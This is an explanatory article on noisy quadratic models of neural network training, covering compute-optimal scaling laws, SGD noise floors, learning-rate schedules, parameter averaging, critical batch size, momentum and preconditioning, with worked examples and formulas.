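# Noisy quadratic models of neural network training and the phases of compute-optimal scaling

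## What is a noisy quadratic model, and what is it meant to explain?

A noisy quadratic model is a simplified mathematical model of how a neural network trains. It keeps the usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, but replaces the network's complicated error surface with a quadratic function of many variables, shaped like a bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Random noise added at each step imitates the noise in real training that comes from using only a little data at a time. Researchers can write down an exact formula for how the quadratic model's error falls during training, which nobody can do for a large language model. They use that formula to study how noise limits the speed of training, and why the error of language models falls so regularly as the models, their data and their computing budgets grow.

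### How training works

A neural network is a function with N adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Even an ideal predictor would have a loss above zero, because text is not fully predictable.

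The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter, and it points uphill. Gradient descent moves the parameters θ a small step the other way, again and again:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \gamma\, g_k$$

Here g is the gradient and γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Computing the exact gradient would require a pass through the whole dataset for each step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random batch of B examples. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and averaging over B independent examples divides the variance of the noise by B. After K updates, training has used B × K examples.

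### The regularity to be explained

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was the bottleneck. In a power law, y ∝ x^(−s), so multiplying x by a given factor always shrinks y by the same fraction, and the curve is a straight line on log-log axes.

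The exponents were small, at 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by about 5%. At that rate, halving the loss through size alone would require a model roughly nine thousand times larger.

Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the network produces its output, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass that produces the gradient costs about twice as much again. That gives 6N operations per token, and for D tokens

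$$C \approx 6ND$$

D is B × K times the length of each training sequence, so C is proportional to N × B × K. The rule is a good approximation. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their counts were always within about 10% of the rule's estimates.

With C fixed, a larger model means fewer tokens. A model is compute-optimal if it has the size that gives the lowest loss for that budget:

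$$N_{\text{opt}}(C),\, D_{\text{opt}}(C) = \underset{6ND\,=\,C}{\arg\min}\; L(N, D)$$

Kaplan's group and Hoffmann's agree that a compute-optimal run ends well before the model stops improving, because past some point the remaining operations would reduce the loss more if they were used to train a bigger model.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size N grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so most of any new compute should go into size. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and train on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier study's use of one training length and one learning-rate schedule for all its models. A loss reading taken partway through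 a long schedule is worse than the final loss of a run whose schedule ends there, so short runs looked less effective than they are.

They then tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation.

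The formula that came out of this work is the one most theory now tries to derive:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A_N}{N^{a}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{b}}$$

E is the irreducible loss, the part due to the unpredictability of text itself. The second term is there because a network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even when perfectly trained. The third is there because training stops after finitely many steps on finitely much data. (The original exponents are α and β, letters that the theory of later sections needs for other quantities.)

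The first published fit of this formula was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the original figures and found that the reported constants did not fit them. The fitting routine had stopped too early, and rounding had added to the error. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The refit is consistent with Chinchilla's ratio. It puts the irreducible loss E at about 1.82, the size term at about 482 divided by N^0.348, and the data term at about 2,085 divided by D^0.366.

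Gopher used its compute to reduce the size term, which was already small. In the refitted formula, its size term is 0.05, its data term is 0.13, and its total loss is about 2.00. Chinchilla's size and data terms are both about 0.08, and its total loss is 1.97.

The best split follows from a little calculus. Replace D by C/(6N), differentiate with respect to N and set the result to zero:

$$N_{\text{opt}} = \left(\frac{a A_N}{b A_D}\right)^{\frac{1}{a+b}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{b}{a+b}}$$

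D_opt then grows as C^(a/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, N_opt and D_opt both grow as the square root of C, and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. The refitted exponents are nearly equal and give N_opt ∝ C^0.51, with about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, a 2025 re-examination, also supports the original guidance.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. It doesn't account for the cost of running the trained model, which is lower for smaller models. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter.

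Scaling laws like the Chinchilla formula are curves fitted to measured losses. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without supplying a complete causal mechanism. The Chinchilla formula does not explain why its exponents should be near a third, or why there should be power laws at all. Explaining this requires a model of training in which the loss can be derived instead of measured.

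### The bowl and its modes

The smallest useful example has two parameters:

$$L(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\theta_1^2 + 0.01\,\theta_2^2\right)$$

This bowl is steep along θ₁ and a hundred times flatter along θ₂. One step of exact gradient descent multiplies θ₁ by (1 − γ) and θ₂ by (1 − 0.01γ). With γ = 1, θ₁ reaches the bottom in a single step, while θ₂ shrinks by only 1% per step and is still at 37% of its starting value after a hundred steps. A larger learning rate would speed up progress along θ₂, but above γ = 2 each step along θ₁ lands farther from the bottom than it started, and the run diverges. The flat direction therefore determines how long training takes, because the steep one limits the learning rate.

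Noise adds a second conflict. A noisy gradient keeps θ₁ jittering around the bottom, more widely when the learning rate is high. Small steps reduce this jitter in the steep direction and lower the loss right away, but they make hardly any progress along the flat one. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this dilemma with a similar bowl.

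With more parameters, the curvature is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each entry is the rate at which the slope along one parameter changes as that parameter or another moves. For the bowl above, the Hessian is diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.01. A general quadratic can also have nonzero off-diagonal entries, which couple the parameters. But because the Hessian is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and it is diagonal in coordinates that run along them. The diagonal entries are then the eigenvalues λ, and each one is the curvature of the bowl along its eigenvector.

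Gradient descent does not care about the change of axes. Grosse, in *A Toy Model*, a chapter of course notes, offers a homely argument: print the contour map of the bowl, draw the downhill arrows on it, and turn the sheet on the desk. The arrows stay where they were on the map. In the new coordinates, with the minimum at the origin, each coordinate obeys its own rule and ignores the rest:

$$\theta_n \;\to\; (1 - \gamma\lambda_n)\,\theta_n, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_n \lambda_n \theta_n^2$$

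A mode is one such eigenvector, together with the share of the loss that belongs to it. A problem with a billion parameters becomes a billion problems with one parameter each, and a school student could solve any of them. (The argument fails for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter separately and so do depend on the choice of axes.)

### Why a quadratic, and at what price

The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, but a quadratic can approximate it locally. By Taylor's theorem, a smooth function near any point equals a quadratic plus a remainder that shrinks quickly as the distance to that point shrinks. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) use this to replace a broad question about arbitrary surfaces with one that an experiment can settle: how far from a given point the quadratic stays accurate. In their tests on a language model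 with 150 million parameters, it stayed accurate over stretches of up to a tenth of the training run, though only late in training.

Wu and colleagues make an older, more indirect argument. Optimisers that repeatedly minimise a quadratic approximation to the loss can often fit deep networks in far fewer steps than SGD. If correcting for curvature saves that many steps, then much of what makes training hard for SGD must already be present in a quadratic.

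A network's Hessian usually has some negative eigenvalues. The loss surface curves downwards along those directions, so a quadratic copy of it would have no minimum. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the current parameters, then expanding the loss to second order. The resulting matrix, called the Gauss-Newton matrix, is the part of the Hessian that remains after the linearisation. It has no negative eigenvalues, so the quadratic never curves downwards.

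Two idealisations remain, the first of which is fixed curvature. Taylor's theorem gives a different local quadratic approximation at each point, whereas the noisy quadratic model uses a single quadratic throughout training. It therefore cannot represent the changes in curvature that occur as a real network trains.

The second is simple noise. The model takes the gradient estimate to be the true gradient plus a random error with mean zero, whose size depends on B but not on where in the bowl the parameters are. Wu and colleagues, who borrowed the model from a 2013 paper by Schaul, Zhang and LeCun, describe the same noise as a random shift in the bowl's minimum at every step, with the curvature kept correct. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the covariance matrix of the noise is diagonal in the same coordinates as the Hessian, and in their simulations they set the two matrices equal. They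 call these assumptions nontrivial. There is a theoretical argument that the matrices should nearly agree once a network's predictions are close to the true distribution, and they measured close agreement for a small image network but only moderate agreement for a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

### Two lines of work, and the exponents p and q

Two groups of researchers have used the noisy quadratic model for different purposes. The first, Zhang and colleagues, wanted to understand optimisers. They used the model to work out when larger batches stop reducing the number of training steps, and checked the answers on real networks. Their model has a fixed number of modes and doesn't account for a network being too small. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, note that simply adding modes to it raises the loss,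 whereas loss falls when a language model grows.

The second group wanted to understand scaling and began with linear regression. The squared error of a linear predictor is a quadratic function of its weights, so the loss is again a bowl, with curvatures set by the statistics of the data. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, took data whose variances across directions follow a power law, passed it through N random features, and fitted a linear predictor to the results. The loss fell as a power law in N and in the amount of data, but increasing one stopped helping when the other was too small. They solved for the best-fitting weights directly, which is equivalent to training with unlimited compute, so their model does not show how to divide a compute budget between model size and training steps.

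Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) later put SGD back in. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, they trained a regression model of this type under a fixed compute budget and found several phases with different rules for the best model size. In one example, the budget is 10 million operations (they drop the factor of 6). A model with 1,600 parameters trains for a long time but lacks capacity, while one with 51,200 parameters has ample capacity but gets through only about 200 examples. The best size is near 6,400 parameters.

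The power-law assumption has some empirical and theoretical support. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe power-law decay of the eigenvalues as ubiquitous in vision and language tasks. They also prove that, for Gaussian data and polynomial activations, this decay persists after a random projection followed by a nonlinearity, with the same exponent up to a logarithmic correction.

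Two numbers describe a bowl of this kind. With the modes in order from steepest to flattest:

- The capacity exponent q sets how fast curvature falls: the n-th eigenvalue is proportional to n^(−q).
- The source exponent p sets how fast the learnable loss falls: at the start of training, the n-th mode holds loss proportional to n^(−p).

A large q means that late modes are very flat and take very long to learn. A large p means that they hardly matter. In this notation, which comes from Li and Maddison, the Chinchilla formula becomes

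$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{P}{N^{\,p-1}} + \frac{Q}{D^{\,(p-1)/q}}$$

where P and Q are constants. The two exponents that Hoffmann's group fitted as free numbers now both come from the shape of the bowl. Read this way, the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues corresponds to p ≈ 1.35 and q ≈ 0.95. The compute-optimal size grows as C^(1/(1+q)), so p drops out of the split altogether, and size and data should grow equally when q = 1. That is also the value Zhang and colleagues had chosen three years before Chinchilla, because it matched the curvatures they estimated in an image network.

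The formula depends on B only through D, so it predicts the same loss for a run with huge batches and few steps as for a run with small batches, many steps and the same D. A noisy quadratic model predicts very different losses for the two runs.

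## What happens to the loss when SGD runs on a noisy quadratic?

Gradient descent acts on each mode of a quadratic separately, so a single mode is enough to show how the learning rate, batch size and number of steps affect the loss.

### One mode

Take a mode with curvature λ and put its minimum at zero. Its share of the loss is ½λθ², and its exact gradient is λθ. A batch of B examples gives this gradient plus an error ξ with mean zero and variance σ²/B, where σ² is the noise variance of a single example. One step of SGD is then

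$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \gamma(\lambda\theta_k + \xi_k) = (1-\gamma\lambda)\,\theta_k - \gamma\,\xi_k$$

Imagine a large number of runs that differ only in the examples they happen to draw. The errors cancel in the average of θ over these runs, so that average follows the path of noiseless gradient descent. They do not cancel in the loss, which depends on θ². Squaring the right-hand side gives a term in θ², a term in ξ², and a cross term in θ times ξ. The cross term averages to zero, because the new error has mean zero wherever θ happens to be. Writing m for the average of θ² over the runs,

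$$m_{k+1} = (1-\gamma\lambda)^2\, m_k + \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2}{B}$$

Every step shrinks the old squared error by a fixed factor and adds a fixed amount of new error. The two effects balance at the value of m that a step leaves unchanged. Setting both sides equal to that value and solving gives the noise floor:

$$m_\infty = \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2/B}{1-(1-\gamma\lambda)^2} = \frac{\gamma\sigma^2}{B\lambda(2-\gamma\lambda)}$$

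The distance between m and the floor shrinks by the factor (1−γλ)² at every step, which gives the full solution:

$$m_k = \underbrace{(1-\gamma\lambda)^{2k}\, m_0}_{\text{bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left[1-(1-\gamma\lambda)^{2k}\right] m_\infty}_{\text{variance}}$$

*Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (Défossez and Bach, 2014) defines the bias as the error a run would have without noise, and the variance as the error it would have if it started at the minimum and only noise moved it away. The bias falls towards zero while the variance rises towards the floor.

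### A worked example

Let the curvature, the noise variance and the initial squared error all equal 1. The table shows the floor for three settings and how long the bias takes to fall to the same level. When the bias reaches that level, the total squared error is about twice the floor.

| Learning rate γ | Batch size B | Noise floor | Steps | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.053 | 14 | 14 |
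| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0053 | 25 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0050 | 264 | 264 |

Starting from the first row, a batch ten times larger and a learning rate ten times smaller both lower the floor about tenfold, and they use nearly the same amount of data to get there. When γλ is small, the floor is roughly (γ/B) × σ²/(2λ), and after BK examples the bias is roughly

$$m_0\, e^{-2\lambda\,(\gamma/B)\,BK}$$

Both expressions contain γ and B only as the ratio γ/B, so two runs with the same ratio have nearly the same loss after the same number of examples.

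The run with the larger batch takes only 25 steps instead of 264, though, so it is much faster if the hardware can process the ten examples of a batch in parallel. But with B = 1,000, keeping γ/B at 0.01 would require γ = 10, and the run would diverge. Past some critical batch size, larger batches save few steps.

### All the modes together

Adding up the modes, each weighted by half its curvature, gives the expected loss above the minimum after K steps:

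$$\tfrac12\sum_n \lambda_n\theta_n(0)^2\,(1-\gamma\lambda_n)^{2K} \;+\; \sum_n \frac{\gamma\,\sigma_n^2}{2B(2-\gamma\lambda_n)}\left[1-(1-\gamma\lambda_n)^{2K}\right]$$

Without noise, a step with learning rate γ multiplies the error in a mode with curvature λ by (1−γλ). If γλ is between 1 and 2, the parameter jumps over the minimum at every step but still lands closer to it each time. If γλ is above 2, the error grows. Without noise, a mode therefore converges only if γ < 2/λ. All modes share one learning rate, so the steepest mode, which has the lowest limit, determines how large γ can be.

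Zhang and colleagues simulated a quadratic with 10,000 modes, where the n-th mode has curvature 1/n. With γ = 1, half the permitted maximum, the bias in the steepest mode vanishes in one step, but the loss in the flattest mode takes about 23,000 steps to fall by 99%. Raising γ to the maximum would at best halve that time.

The noise floor comes mostly from the steepest modes. When noise variance equals curvature, as in the same simulations, and γ is small, a mode with curvature λ adds about γλ/(4B) to the floor. The steepest hundred modes then account for just over half of the total.

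Additive noise of this kind does not move the stability limit, but the floor it creates rises steeply as γ approaches that limit. In the one-mode example with B = 1, the floor is 1 at γ = 1 and 19 at γ = 1.9.

Theorists often approximate the discrete steps of SGD with smooth motion in continuous time. For one mode, this amounts to dropping the γ²λ² from (1−γλ)² = 1 − 2γλ + γ²λ². The floor then becomes γσ²/(2Bλ), which is accurate for small steps but stays finite at any learning rate, so the approximation doesn't capture the instability at large learning rates. *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) derives continuous-time equations that keep the dropped term. Its equation for the average path also has a force that pushes the parameters away from regions of high curvature, but this force is zero on a quadratic because the curvature is the same everywhere.

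### Noise that depends on the error

So far the noise has had the same strength everywhere in the bowl. In real training the noise comes from sampling data, and its strength depends on how wrong the model is. Linear regression with a single weight shows why. An example has an input x and a target y, the prediction is θx, and the loss is ½(θx − y)². Let e be the distance of θ from the best weight, and let r be the part of y that even the best weight fails to predict. The gradient from this example is

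$$x^2 e - x r \;=\; \lambda e \;+\; (x^2-\lambda)\,e \;-\; x r$$

where λ, the average of x², is the curvature of the full loss. The first term on the right is the true gradient. The middle term is multiplicative noise: it is there because this example's curvature x² differs from the average, and it vanishes when e does. The last term is additive noise, which remains even at the minimum.

Dieuleveut, Flammarion and Bach (2016), in *Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger Convergence Rates for Least-Squares Regression*, point out that the noise would be purely additive if we knew the input statistics exactly and sampled only the targets. Ordinary SGD has both additive and multiplicative noise. Theorists often leave out the multiplicative noise because it is harder to analyse.

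Only additive noise produces a floor. In *The Power of Interpolation*, Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017) studied models with enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. The residual r is then zero for all examples, and the noise vanishes along with the error. They proved that SGD with a constant learning rate converges exponentially in this case, as full gradient descent does. The floor remains for a language model trained on each text only once, because the next token is not fully predictable and so the residuals do not vanish.

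For one mode with both kinds of noise, let v be the variance of the curvature x² across examples. Averaging over a batch divides it by B, and the recursion becomes

$$m_{k+1} = \left[(1-\gamma\lambda)^2 + \frac{\gamma^2 v}{B}\right] m_k + \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2}{B}$$

(This assumes that the residuals are independent of the inputs. Otherwise bias and variance do not add up exactly, but Défossez and Bach give twice their sum as an upper bound on the loss.)

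### A tighter limit on the learning rate

The squared error stays bounded only if the factor in square brackets is below 1. Expanding the square and dividing by γλ turns this condition into

$$\gamma\lambda + \frac{\gamma}{B}\cdot\frac{v}{\lambda} < 2$$

The second term disappears with very large batches, leaving the noiseless limit. It can dominate when batches are small, and then the ratio γ/B has to stay low.

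If x has a Gaussian distribution, v is 2λ². For λ = 1, the largest stable learning rate is then 0.67 with single examples, 1.67 with batches of 10, and 1.96 with batches of 100. Multiplicative noise also raises the loss floor, slightly at small learning rates and substantially at large ones. With B = 1, the floor is 0.059 at γ = 0.1, compared with 0.053 in the purely additive model, and 1.0 at γ = 0.5, compared with 0.33. At γ = 0.7 the run diverges, although the additive model predicts a floor of 0.54.

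Without residuals, the same recursion also shows how much a larger batch helps. With λ = 1 and the best learning rate for each batch size B, each step multiplies the squared error by 2/(B + 2). One step with a batch of ten leaves 17% of the error, whereas ten steps with one example each leave under 2%. Ma and colleagues found more generally that a batch size of one makes the best use of computation if it is acceptable to run the steps sequentially.

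With many modes, multiplicative noise also couples the modes. An example moves the parameters along its own input vector, so an error in one mode causes noise in all the others. For Gaussian inputs, the noise that a remaining loss L causes in mode n has variance of about 2Lλ/B. Put this into the formula for the floor, assume that γλ is small, and the mode settles at a squared error of about γL/B. Multiplying by half the curvature and adding up all modes gives a loss of

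$$\frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)}{2B}\, L$$

where Tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of all its eigenvalues. If the fraction in front of L exceeds 1, a loss of L causes enough noise to sustain a loss greater than L, and the run diverges. The ratio γ/B must therefore stay below about 2/Tr(H). For single examples, Défossez and Bach proved that the stable learning rate is never above 2/Tr(H), whatever the distribution of the inputs.

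For the quadratic with 10,000 modes, the trace is about 9.8. If its noise came from sampled data, the learning rate limit at batch size one would be about 0.2 instead of 2. Nearly half of the trace comes from the 9,900 flattest modes, which don't affect the noiseless limit.

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived the exact limit for any batch size near a minimum that fits every example. They proved that reducing the batch size never raises the limit. The one-mode formula, applied along the steepest direction, gives an upper bound on it. They also found that SGD with batch size B has the same limit as a procedure that uses a single random example on about one step in B and the whole dataset on the rest. From this they conclude that even moderate batch sizes bring SGD close to the noiseless limit.

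The size of a "moderate" batch depends on the data. By their bound, the batch size needed to guarantee a small gap grows with the variance of the curvature across examples. In the 150-million-parameter language model that Meterez and colleagues tested, noise still set the limit at batches of 64 sequences but not at 1,024.

These limits all concern the average squared error, which a few runs with very large errors can dominate. Meterez and colleagues give an example with two training examples, with curvatures 1 and 3. With γ = 1 and B = 1, each step multiplies the error by either 0 or −2, with equal probability. After ten steps, 1,023 runs in 1,024 are exactly at the minimum. The remaining one has an error 1,024 times its initial size, and because of it the average squared error has doubled at every step. The limit from the formula is γ = 0.8, so this process counts as unstable, although a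 typical run converges.

### Removing the floor

The floor is proportional to the learning rate γ when steps are small, so lowering γ during training lowers the floor. In the one-mode example with additive noise and B = 1, a run that takes 14 steps at γ = 0.1 and then switches to γ = 0.01 reaches a squared error of 0.01 after 162 steps in total. A run that uses γ = 0.01 throughout needs 264 steps.

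Schaul, Zhang and LeCun (2012), in *No More Pesky Learning Rates* (the conference version is from 2013), worked out which learning rate lowers the expected loss most in the very next step. For one mode, setting the derivative of the recursion to zero gives

$$\gamma_k = \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{m_k}{m_k + \sigma^2/(B\lambda^2)}$$

Far from the minimum, this rate is close to 1/λ, the value that would reach the minimum in one step if there were no noise. As the error shrinks, so does the learning rate. In the example, the rule produces the rates 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and a squared error of 1/(k+1) after k steps. Wu and colleagues proved that no other sequence of rates does better on a single mode, for a run of any length.

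With these rates, SGD comes close to taking an ordinary average. In Schaul and colleagues' model, each example has a quadratic loss with its own minimum, and the target of SGD is the mean of those minima. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) shows that if the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the parameter after k steps is exactly the mean of the first k minima.

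With several modes, this schedule can be extremely slow. If the rate at step k is c/k, the bias in a mode with curvature λ shrinks as k^(−2cλ). For c = 1 and λ = 0.01, three quarters of the initial squared error remains after a million steps. A constant rate of 1 reaches the same point in about 14 steps. A badly chosen c can cause the same problem even in a single mode. In simulations with curvature 1, Schaul and colleagues found that a rate of 1/k did better than their own method, which estimates the best rate from the observed gradients, but 0.2/k did very poorly. To remove the floor completely, the rate has to go to zero, but slowly enough that the sum of all the rates is infinite. On a finite budget, Wu and colleagues found it better to keep the rate high while the flat modes make progress, then lower it to reduce the noise in the steep ones. This makes the loss higher for most of the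 run but lower at the end.

The alternative is to leave the learning rate alone and average the parameters over the steps. The reason this works takes two lines of algebra. Add up the one-mode update over K steps, then divide by γλK:

$$\bar\theta_K = \frac{\theta_0-\theta_K}{\gamma\lambda K} \;-\; \frac{1}{\lambda K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\xi_k$$

The square of the first term falls as 1/(γK)². The second term is an average of K independent errors, and its variance, σ²/(λ²BK), does not depend on γ. A high learning rate therefore makes the bias decay faster and adds almost no noise to the average. In the example with γ = 0.1 and B = 1, the average over 264 steps has a squared error of about 0.005, while the parameter itself still fluctuates with a variance of 0.053. Défossez and Bach derived the same two rates of decay for sampled data with many modes.

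Averaging works this well only because the loss is quadratic. *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)* (Bach and Moulines, 2013) explains that with a constant learning rate γ, the parameters eventually fluctuate around a fixed centre, and their average converges to that centre. The gradient averaged over these fluctuations must be zero. When the gradient is a linear function of the parameters, as it is for a quadratic loss, the centre is therefore exactly at the minimum. For other losses, the distance between the centre and the minimum is typically of order γ².

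A plain average also includes the poor early parameters forever, so its bias falls far more slowly than that of the latest parameters. An exponential moving average avoids this by giving old values less and less weight. Zhang and colleagues derived its floor. If each step keeps 99% of the old average, the floor in the example drops from 0.053 to 0.0046. The floor stays above zero because an average with a fixed memory covers only a fixed number of errors.

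Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, therefore let the memory grow in proportion to the steps taken so far. They tested constant learning rates with this kind of averaging on language models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, and the final losses were close to those of runs with a carefully tuned decay. They also tried batches of 4,096 sequences on the smaller model. If decay helps by suppressing noise, it should help little at that batch size, because the large batch already suppresses most of the noise. The constant rate with averaging did generally beat the decaying schedule there, at every training length above 20 tokens per parameter.

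## How do batch size, momentum and preconditioning affect training time?

Hardware can process the examples of a batch in parallel, so a larger batch shortens training whenever it reduces the number of steps, even if it uses more data in total.

### Steps against batch size

The formula for the expected loss shows how far this can go. Take again the 10,000-mode quadratic that Zhang and colleagues simulated in 2019, with curvature 1/n and noise variance equal to the curvature. They chose the number of modes to match the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature that they had estimated in a small image network. Each parameter starts at a typical distance of 1 from the minimum, so the initial loss is about 4.9, and the target is 0.01. With the best constant learning rate for each batch size, the formula gives approximately these numbers:

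| Batch size B | Steps K | Examples used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000,000 | 6.0 million |
| 10 | 605,000 | 6.0 million |
| 100 | 62,000 | 6.2 million |
| 1,000 | 10,400 | 10.4 million |
| 10,000 | 7,300 | 73 million |
| 100,000 | 6,800 | 680 million |

Up to a batch size of about 100, increasing the batch size tenfold cuts the number of training steps almost tenfold, which is called perfect scaling. The returns then diminish, and going beyond 10,000 saves hardly any steps, because even exact gradients would need about 6,700.

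The bend comes from the stability limit on the learning rate γ. To get the noise floor below the target, γ/B must stay near 0.0034, so γ reaches its limit of 2 at a batch size B of about 600. A lower target loss requires a lower γ/B, which moves the bend to larger batches.

### The gradient noise scale

The critical batch size owes its usual definition to McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. They asked how much a single step can lower the loss. Let G be the true gradient, H the Hessian, and Σ the covariance matrix of the gradient from one example. Expanding the loss to second order and averaging over random batches gives

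$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta-\gamma g)] \approx L(\theta) - \gamma |G|^2 + \tfrac12\gamma^2\left(G^\top H G + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

The second term is the gain from moving downhill. The terms in γ² are the cost of overshooting, first from the true gradient and then from the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives the best learning rate and the improvement it brings:

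$$\gamma_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\gamma_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad \Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top H G}$$

Here γ_max and ΔL_max are the values for an exact gradient, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale, the batch size at which a step makes half the progress it would make with an exact gradient. For a single mode, the formula for γ_opt is equivalent to the greedy learning rate of Schaul and colleagues.

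Suppose for a moment that the noise scale stays constant throughout training. A run with batch size B then needs K = K_min(1 + B_noise/B) steps, where K_min is the number with exact gradients. It uses D = BK = D_min(1 + B/B_noise) examples, where D_min = K_min × B_noise. Eliminating B leaves a hyperbola:

$$\left(\frac{K}{K_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{D}{D_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

The noise scale changes during real training, so McCandlish and colleagues fitted this curve to complete runs at many batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as D_min/K_min, the minimum amount of data divided by the minimum number of steps. A run at that batch size takes twice each minimum.

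For the quadratic in the table, D_min/K_min is about 900. The hyperbola predicts 12,700 steps at a batch size of 1,000, but the exact number is 10,400, so the true curve bends somewhat more sharply.

The noise scale contains the Hessian, which takes a lot of compute to measure. If all curvatures were equal, the noise scale would reduce to Tr(Σ)/|G|², the total variance of the gradient divided by its squared length. This "simple" noise scale takes almost no extra compute to measure during training. McCandlish and colleagues compared it with critical batch sizes from full training runs on image, language and game-playing tasks, and it usually gave the right order of magnitude. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a small autoencoder to over 10 million observations for an agent playing the video game Dota 2, where a full sweep would have taken too much compute and the figure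 is only a lower bound. The critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during a run.

It is surprising that the noise scale predicts the critical batch size, because the derivation looks only one step ahead, and the learning rate that is best for a single step is a poor choice when curvatures differ widely. The 10,000-mode quadratic offers an explanation. Its noise scale is only 1.4 at the start. Near the end of a well-tuned run with small batches, most of the remaining gradient comes from the jitter of the parameters around the minimum, and the ratio of learning rate to batch size, γ/B, sets the size of that jitter. The noise scale is then about 800, close to the critical batch size of 900, because it reflects the tuned learning rate. The simple noise scale would give about 3,500. With a learning rate ten times too low, the noise scale would eventually settle about ten times higher,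 an inflation that McCandlish and colleagues warn about, although the critical batch size would be the same.

### What momentum and preconditioning change

Momentum, in its oldest form (Polyak's, or "heavy ball"), moves the parameters along a running sum of past gradients:

$$v_{k+1} = \beta v_k + g_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \gamma v_{k+1}$$

The momentum factor β lies between 0 and 1. Each gradient contributes to later steps with weights 1, β, β² and so on, which add up to 1/(1−β). Zhang and colleagues showed that when the learning rate γ is small, momentum therefore behaves like plain SGD with an effective learning rate of γ/(1−β). The bias decays faster and the noise floor rises, both by a factor of 1/(1−β). At small batch sizes, the noise already determines the best effective learning rate, so momentum is just another way to set it.

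With large batches, stability limits the learning rate, and momentum does help. For exact gradients and a steepest curvature of 1, a momentum factor of 0.9 raises the limit on the effective learning rate from 2 to 38. With the best settings, plain gradient descent removes 0.02% of the error per step in the flattest of the 10,000 modes, and momentum removes about 2%.

Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix P before each step, ideally a P that makes the curvature more equal across directions. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, does this roughly by dividing each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. K-FAC does it more thoroughly by estimating each layer's curvature from two small matrices. Zhang and colleagues idealised both as P = H^r, with r between 0 (plain SGD) and 1. This effectively changes each curvature λ to λ^(1−r), so the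 ratio κ between the largest and smallest curvature shrinks to κ^(1−r).

Preconditioning also adds noise, because P amplifies the noise in flat directions. In the 10,000-mode example with r = ½, the floor at a given learning rate is twenty times higher, but the flattest mode learns a hundred times faster. The faster learning outweighs the added noise even at a batch size of one, where reaching the target takes about 1.4 million examples instead of 6 million. With exact gradients, it takes about 80 steps instead of 6,700. The critical batch size rises from about 900 to about 17,000.

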